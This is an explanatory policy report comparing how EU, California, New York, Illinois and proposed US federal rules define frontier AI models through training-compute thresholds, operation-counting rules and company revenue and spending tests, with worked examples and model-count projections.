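# How EU, California and Proposed US Federal Definitions of Frontier AI Models Put Different Testing and Disclosure Duties on One Model

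## The laws and bills, and what it means for them to conflict

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One company trains it at great cost, and millions of people and businesses use it for many kinds of work. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that puts extra duties on the companies that make these models, mostly to assess them for dangerous abilities, publish documents about them and report serious accidents. Several members of the US Congress want a federal law too, but Congress had not passed one as of early December 2026.

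The laws target much the same companies but use different criteria. All of them include a test based on the computing power used to train the model. The American laws add a test of company revenue, and the main federal bill also adds one of spending on AI. The European law lets officials designate a model based on its capabilities. A company that sells one model everywhere may therefore have duties under European law but none under Californian law. Or it may have duties under both, and have to document the same safety work for different readers on different deadlines.

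### Training compute, and why lawmakers count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model of this kind consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer repeatedly runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its output a little each time. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares training compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

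The unit in the laws' thresholds is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A FLOP count is a total, while FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. Specialists also confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, wrongly spells out the thresholds' unit as operations per second.

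SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows the difference between computing speed and total computation because it used both. It defined a large computing cluster by speed, at least 10^20 operations per second, and a covered model by the total used in training, more than 10^26 operations. A cluster running constantly at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the covered-model threshold. A cluster a tenth as fast would take almost four months. The bill would have treated models trained on the two clusters alike, because their training compute would be the same.

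California's legislators explained why they singled out a few models in the opening findings of SB 53, the law they passed after the veto (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They wanted the public to have warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems, and they did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. Sexton adds that the abilities of frontier models are hard to predict, which is a reason to watch the newest ones most closely.

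Compute is a stand-in for those abilities. Models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider whether a developer can determine early and simply if the law applies. The department must also consider whether outsiders can check the answer. Compute is harder for them to check, and Sexton can report only that a handful of models "are believed" to have passed 10^26.

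The other weakness is that a count of operations measures how much computing went into training a model, which is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is. The legislators acknowledged this in the same findings. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law.

### Where 10^26 came from

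The American figure goes back to President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order required a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government on the training and on its safety tests. This threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department worked out a better technical definition. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

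By then, a California bill had already adopted the number. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the law firm Foley (2024) noted that July that its threshold mirrored Biden's. The bill also added a cost test. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a covered model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices when training began.

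The second test's threshold of $100 million, spread over 10^26 operations, comes to one dollar per 10^18 operations. While cloud computing costs more than that, every model above 10^26 operations also meets the cost test, so the test excludes nothing. Once the price falls below a dollar, models just over the compute threshold drop out, and more follow as the price keeps falling. The bill also indexed the $100 million to inflation, which would exclude more models over time. The cost test was a way to narrow the law's coverage as computing got cheaper, without a new vote. A model made by further training an existing covered model had its own, lower tests of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

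The bill failed mostly because of what it required of those models. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. According to CSIS, industry strongly opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He also commissioned an expert report, which was published in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. SB 53, also by Wiener, followed that September. It dropped the shutdown duty, the release ban and the $100 million test, but kept the 10^26 threshold.

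New York, Illinois and the main federal bill have since used the same figure. Every frontier AI law enacted in the US now uses what began as a temporary threshold in an executive order that has since been revoked. This doesn't make 10^26 a bad threshold, but it has lasted more because each drafter wanted to match the last one than because of any finding that danger begins there.

### Which measures bind, and since when

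Eight measures matter for a company releasing a frontier model, and in early December 2026 they stood as follows.

| Measure | Kind | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding law | In force, with enforcement | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Binding state law | In force | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
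| New York RAISE Act | Binding state law | Signed, not yet in effect | Signed December 19, 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding state law | Signed, not yet in effect | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in the US House | Split into separate bills | Released June 4, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill in the US House | In committee, sponsor rewriting it | Introduced July 23, 2026; new summary November 19, 2026 |
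| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for companies | In effect | Signed June 2, 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitments | In effect | Signed September 29, 2026 |

Most of the EU AI Act regulates uses of AI rather than frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from a short list of banned practices to uses that carry little or no risk. A 2026 package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, added a ban, effective this December, on "nudification" apps and similar systems. The Act's separate rules on models cover any general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, its name for a model that can do a wide range of tasks. These rules apply to the model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

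Providers of all such models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data. Providers of models in the top tier, GPAI models with systemic risk, must also assess risks and report incidents, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if it used more than 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces these rules. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

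California's SB 53 has a narrower scope and imposes lighter duties. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train a foundation model (roughly the American term for a GPAI model) with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

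Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Europe's concept of systemic risk is much broader. According to CSIS, it includes harms that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

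The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the New York and California laws now have largely identical scope and core requirements. New York's law still differs in setting a shorter deadline for incident reports, requiring large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services, and letting that department make further rules. Registration has already opened. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law on verification by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills at earlier stages.

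Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the Great American AI Act in June as a 269-page discussion draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes safety plans and outside audits every six months for the largest developers, and a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the two representatives split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

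That bill keeps the 10^26 line and sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would create a new office in the Commerce Department to run the system. It would also preempt, or displace, state law by stopping states from imposing their own new duties on developers in the same areas. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed no action after the House sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced.

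The federal bill's July text may never get a vote. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but ten days later the full text was still to come, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will decide what comes next. The state laws are enacted, while the federal bill is a proposal whose author is already revising the published text.

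Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement. It uses classified benchmarking to decide which models count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so a company cannot look up the cutoff in advance as it can with the 10^26-operation threshold.

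The September accord is a set of promises that companies signed with President Trump. On December 3 the White House said that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Neither the accord nor the December commitments displace any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that the administration's other attempts to limit state regulation consist of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute.

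### Duplication, mismatch and contradiction

Trade groups often call these laws and bills a patchwork. The word covers problems that differ widely in cost and in who can fix them. Any conflict between two of these laws is a duplication, a mismatch or a contradiction.

Duplication means doing the same thing twice. California and New York both require a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, with much the same contents. A company can write one document and use it in both states. The extra cost is mainly the time lawyers spend checking that the document meets both states' requirements.

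In a mismatch, two laws govern one task but differ on its content or timing. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York's RAISE Act gives 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes one has occurred. A company can comply with both by meeting New York's deadline everywhere, and probably will. Its reports will be less informed as a result, because it will know less about what went wrong on day three than on day fifteen, though California lets developers amend a report later. In practice, the strictest deadline then applies even where lawmakers chose a longer one.

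A contradiction is a pair of duties that no company can meet at once, however much it spends. Contradictions are rarer than the debate suggests. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association gave the example of online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal information needed to do so. Where the limit is on retention, these duties don't quite contradict each other, because a site could check a document and delete it immediately. If one law required the site to keep the proof and another forbade keeping it, the site could not comply with both.

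The test for a contradiction has to assume that the company stays in both markets. If leaving one counted as compliance, no two laws would ever contradict each other. There is also no contradiction when EU law covers a model and California law does not, because only one set of duties applies, though the company still has to work out which laws apply.

The distinction matters because companies can deal with duplication and mismatch on their own, at some expense, but only a legislature, a regulator or a court can remove a contradiction. Drafters can also prevent contradictions. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to comply with "any federal or state law", so a company could follow a secrecy rule from Congress without violating SB 53. The clause does not mention foreign law, so a developer bound to secrecy by a European rule would have to rely on another permitted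 ground, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

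## The compute test: 10^25 in Europe, 10^26 in the United States, and how operations are counted

Whether a company owes any of these duties depends first on its model's training compute. The American threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. Passing the European threshold creates a presumption, which the provider can contest, whereas the American threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model.

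### What crossing each threshold does

The AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials can't easily establish that while a model is still in training, so the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider shows otherwise.

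As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The definition contains no presumption that a developer could rebut. The law covers a chatbot trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 9.9 × 10^25, regardless of how dangerous either turns out to be. The FRONTIER Act's definition takes the same form.

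Both thresholds matter before training ends. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate is over 10^25 operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they reached it. If it is under, they must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, including after release. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model on which it "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so it can hold that status before it has a frontier model. SB 53 has no equivalent of the two-week notice.

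The EU also has a much lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The Act doesn't give a number, but under the guidelines a model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

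The 10^23 figure comes from a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters (here, the model's weights) as general. The Commission looked at eight unnamed models of roughly that size and found that their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The threshold matches the billion-parameter mark only loosely, since one language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it and another with only 600 million falls above it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the number because several of the smaller models in its original sample came from academic groups and nonprofits, and it thought those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

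The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech exceeds the threshold but isn't general-purpose, because its task is too narrow. A model below it is still general-purpose if it competently handles a wide range of tasks. California sets no compute threshold for a "foundation model", and has little need for one because its frontier threshold is a thousand times higher than the EU's lower one. The transcription model would fall outside SB 53 at any scale, because it wasn't designed for general output.

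### How to estimate the operations

A developer can estimate the operations from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, with the chips averaging half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, 10^25 takes about 5.6 million chip-hours and 10^26 about 56 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the European threshold in under two and a half days and the American one in a little over three weeks.

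The other method starts from the model's design. For a common type of language model the formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The six is roughly two operations per parameter for each token on the way forward through the model, plus four on the way back, when the training process works out how to adjust the weights. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's sample trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion is about 7.5 × 10^22.

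Neither method gives an exact count. The guidelines accept an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold. SB 53 states no tolerance, so a developer near 10^26 has to decide for itself how accurate its estimate needs to be.

The guidelines count every operation equally, whether the chip uses high-precision numbers or the lower-precision ones that speed up training. SB 53 also counts integer operations, which the AI Act doesn't mention, so a developer couldn't keep its SB 53 count low by training with integer arithmetic.

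### Which operations go into the total

Developers build a model in stages. Pre-training, which gives the model most of its general abilities, trains it on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains it on smaller, chosen sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scores well. Developers also use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data. All of this takes computing power, and the laws differ on how much of it counts toward the total.

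The EU counts compute broadly. Another recital names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For private synthetic data, this includes discarded samples, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. If it merges the weights of earlier models into the new one, or starts training from existing weights, it also counts the compute that produced those weights.

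Providers can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can tell that data apart from other public data. They can also leave out evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and failed experiments that produced only lessons for the engineers. Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, doesn't count either. These rules apply to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's weights.

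SB 53 covers this in one sentence, which says the total "shall include" the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. It doesn't mention synthetic data, testing or reward models. The FRONTIER Act broadly follows California but is even vaguer. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would count the original run and "any subsequent substantial modification", and would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write criteria for what is substantial. Under that wording, a light round of fine-tuning might add nothing to the total.

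| Computing spent on | EU count toward 10^25 | SB 53 count toward 10^26 | FRONTIER Act summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts if the change is "substantial" |
| Private synthetic data, with rejects | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
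| Evaluations and red-teaming | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Accepted error in the estimate | 30% | None stated | None stated |

Some gaps in California's column may work against the developer by making the Californian total larger than the European one on certain items. For example, the European guidelines expressly exempt reward models, but California's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning could well include them.

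### One model with two totals

Suppose a company uses 6.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. Pre-training and reinforcement learning together use 9.5 × 10^25 operations. Including the synthetic data brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26.

The model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 on any reading of the rules. Pre-training alone is six and a half times the threshold, and would still be more than four times the threshold if the company had overestimated it by 30%. The model would also stay far above the threshold if the company published its synthetic data and left it out of the count. In California, the total is 5% below the threshold without the synthetic data and 5% above it with the synthetic data, so the model is a frontier model only if that data counts.

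The computing power used to generate synthetic training data arguably counts, because "shall include" normally introduces an incomplete list and the company generated the data only to train the model. However, the definition covers computing power used to train a model, and writing text with another model isn't training in the ordinary sense. The legislature also named two kinds of later training but not synthetic data, although a European text that named it already existed. The narrower reading seems to fit the wording slightly better, but not by enough for a company to rely on it comfortably, so a company that wants certainty has to act as if the law applies.

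Even under the broader reading, it is unclear whether the operations spent on rejected samples count. If the company kept one sample in ten, producing the samples it used took only 1 × 10^24 operations, and counting those alone gives a total of 9.6 × 10^25, again under the threshold. Measurement is also uncertain. An error of 30% either way on 9.5 × 10^25 gives a range from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, so the company might not know which side of the threshold it was on even if California settled the legal question.

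The company would also give two different totals in good faith. Its notice to the Commission would report a total above 10^26, because European rules include the synthetic data, while its lawyers in California would maintain that the total was below 10^26. If the company then used 6 × 10^24 operations on another round of reinforcement learning after release, the Californian total would reach 1.01 × 10^26 without any synthetic data, and the already released model would become a frontier model there.

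Now suppose the company makes a smaller, cheaper version by distillation, training a "student" model on the output of a larger "parent". Training the student takes 5 × 10^24 operations, including those used to generate the parent's output. That is half the European threshold, and the guidelines let the company leave out the computing that trained the parent. Based on its own compute, the student is an ordinary general-purpose model with no presumption of systemic risk.

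However, the guidelines also treat any development by the same provider after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a student is legally the same model as its top-tier parent, it belongs in the top tier whatever its own compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law blog's commentary, interprets the rule as keeping smaller variants of a general-purpose model within the general-purpose category. By the same logic, smaller variants should also keep systemic-risk status, though there is a better case for treating a student as a new model if it had its own large pre-training run. The case would be stronger still if a different company trained the student using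 only the parent's output.

The student is almost certainly outside California's law, because its compute is one-twentieth of the threshold. It could be covered only if distillation counted as a "material modification" of the parent and the two models' totals were added together. Even then, without the compute used to generate the synthetic data, the sum of 9.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24 is exactly 10^26, and the statute requires more than that. The FRONTIER Act summary would also exclude the student, unless the official writing the criteria decided that distilling a model substantially modifies it. A company could therefore sell the student to far more people than the parent and owe Californian duties at most for the parent.

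### How many models are above each threshold

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Its list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP runs to about mid-2025 and includes 33 models. Epoch couldn't confidently rule out another 22. It gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33, and 23 of those fall between the European and American thresholds. Only Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. For a while, then, California's later law would not have covered nearly any of the models that the EU presumed to carry systemic risk. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, is a real counterpart to the invented model above.

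These are estimates, some of them rough. Companies often don't publish enough to work out a model's compute, so Epoch AI infers it from the model's scores on standard tests or gives no number. Epoch's *Data on AI Models* labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and Claude Opus 4 is in the least certain group. Epoch puts that model's compute at about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so outsiders can't tell whether it crossed the American threshold of 10^26.

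GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations in March 2023, and companies announced about two more a month during 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about 17 months. GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) and Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26, released in February 2025) fit that rate almost exactly. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its key findings is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, or fifty times the European threshold.

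Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. It estimates the size of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of runs, then distributes a growing number of models below that size in the pattern seen since 2010.

Epoch also ran two alternative scenarios. If investment stalls and only a few developers stay near the frontier, there would be about 10 models above the threshold by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If spending booms and spreads across more developers, there would be 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. Even in the low scenario, regulators would have several times as many models to deal with as when they wrote the laws.

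The projections count training runs, but regulators applying a law may count differently. Epoch treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who counted each released variant separately would list more models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. By May 2025, Epoch had found at least 324 models that were probably above the lowest threshold, 10^23. Fewer than half of them were notable enough for its main dataset, so the real number must have been higher.

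Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an April article for the news service MLex, that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission hadn't committed to one, although an internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

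### Whether compute is a good stand-in for danger

The operation count is a useful indirect measure of danger only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and capability is related to risk.

Epoch indirectly tested the first link while checking its own method. It hid the known compute of several models, predicted it from their test scores, and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Since the two legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, this is decent evidence that compute and capability are correlated.

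It also shows that a fixed threshold can sort models near it badly. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with more than four times as much compute.

Part of the reason is that developers keep finding training methods that get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a given count means a more capable model each year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, warned that thresholds might need very frequent updates for this reason. Among the largest models, more compute can also fail to produce a much more capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes Grok 4 as pre-trained on more data than any other model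 to date, yet not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some in the industry suspected that xAI's competitors had better methods.

Computing done at the time of use is a newer and probably larger problem. A model can reason at length before it answers, or try a problem many times and pick the best attempt, so its developer can reach a given level of ability with less training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing this kind of computing, suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts. The figure is illustrative, but if it were right, the second model would be below both thresholds, since neither law counts computing at the time of use. Epoch won't estimate the compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their test scores, because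 the extra computing at the time of use may change the relationship between the two.

That extra computing adds to the cost of every use, which limits how far a small model can replace a large one in everyday products. The limit matters less for the harms these laws target, because a person who needs only one working cyberattack can afford a single large bill.

Distillation weakens the count in a similar way, as the student model above shows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning, and splitting a training run across several reporting boundaries among the ways a developer could get around a compute threshold.

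The count also fits language models better than other kinds. Epoch looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 and found none, and it puts the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 below 10^23. The *California Report* adds that compute has little predictive power for risk because it does not reflect how companies distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. A modest model inside hiring software at thousands of firms can do a lot of harm. This objection is sound for AI risk in general, but it is weaker against SB 53, which has a short list of catastrophic harms, than against the EU's broader concept of systemic risk.

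Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points but reply that no other measure is available before there is a model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international institutions, supports the thresholds partly because they can trigger an audit or risk assessment before a training run begins. Some of the most worrying incidents could happen inside the company before release, and a law that applied only after testing would miss them.

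They also argue that compute is easy to verify, but this argument is weaker. The *California Report* says only that compute "may be externally verifiable" by those who run or monitor computing facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its runs. The proposal for national and international institutions would make access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining the regulatory scheme, which might help, but neither Europe nor California does that. For now, both rely on what developers report. Outside estimates like Epoch's can expose a grossly false figure, but they can't settle a dispute over one as close to the 10^26 threshold as 9.5 × 10^25.

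Even critics of compute thresholds accept that compute works as a first filter. *Beyond Training* calls thresholds "a useful pre-screen" for finding potentially capable models, and the *California Report* recommended against using training compute alone. Compute is a good filter if a better test follows it. In Europe, the threshold only creates a presumption, which a provider can contest, and officials can also apply the rules to models below it. In California, the number decides whether a general-purpose model is a frontier model, so the errors described here directly affect which models the law covers.

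The two systems also need opposite corrections as the technology improves. The EU's top tier is for models that match the most advanced of the day, and a fixed threshold of 10^25 covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier as it advances, which argues for raising the threshold. The American laws target a fixed amount of harm. Because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a model capable of that harm, these laws may need a lower threshold or an additional test. According to its summary, the FRONTIER Act would let officials change the compute threshold by rule, but only upward.

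## The money test: revenue, spending and company size

Early supporters of compute thresholds expected them to exempt small companies automatically. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, made that argument when the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which was more than small developers could afford. But the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls over time. A training run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 56 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, so each one-dollar drop in the hourly price of a chip cuts the cost by about $56 million.

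American legislators therefore added a test of the company. SB 1047 had used the model's training cost. SB 53 and the laws that followed it use the developer's revenue, and the FRONTIER Act relies mostly on its AI spending. In the state laws and both Obernolte-Trahan proposals, the money test applies only to companies that already meet the compute test, so it can exempt a company or put it in a lighter tier but can't bring a new one in. A company with $100 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations has no frontier duties under any of these laws or proposals.

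The EU has no money test. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the AI Act's top tier as a class of models, and the duties fall on whichever company provides the model. A start-up with no sales that trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations has the same basic duties as Google, unless it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Size affects only how a firm complies, and the Act's preamble calls for simpler methods for small and medium-sized firms. CSIS found that frontier AI rules in different places impose similar duties but differ in what they govern, and the money test is an example of that difference.

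### The thresholds

The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same revenue test. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the California and New York definitions "materially identical".

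Gross revenue means sales before costs, so a company that loses billions a year can still count as large. The formula covers sales of non-AI products and sales outside the state, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would count its grocery sales.

Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In the same round of changes, they dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

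In California and New York, revenue decides only whether a frontier developer counts as large and so has heavier duties. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, while California has no such exemption. A university with more than $500 million in revenue, as many large ones have, could therefore be a large frontier developer in California but exempt in New York for the same model.

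The Great American AI Act draft kept the states' threshold for large developers, which Broadband Breakfast puts at $500 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also added a lower threshold, under which a company needed gross revenue above $50 million to be a frontier developer at all. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with well over 10^26 operations would have had no frontier duties under the draft, not even a transparency report.

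The FRONTIER Act removed that lower line, so every company that trains a frontier model would have some duties. It moved the $50 million figure up a tier and added a spending test there. The bill's July text sets two upper tiers, and a company must meet both the revenue and the spending figure to enter either.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | Period |
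|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | No money test | Revenue over $500 million | No such tier | Preceding calendar year |
| Great American AI Act draft | Revenue over $50 million | Revenue over $500 million | No such tier | Annual for the $500 million test |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No money test | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months, checked on the first of each month |

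The FRONTIER Act's figures are three-year totals. Its $1 billion figure averages about $333 million a year, and its $50 million revenue minimum for the large tier averages less than $17 million. A company with steady sales at the states' threshold of $500 million a year would take in $1.5 billion over three years, thirty times that minimum. The very large tier starts at average spending of about $3.3 billion a year, and companies in it would also need a licensed outside body to assess their safety work.

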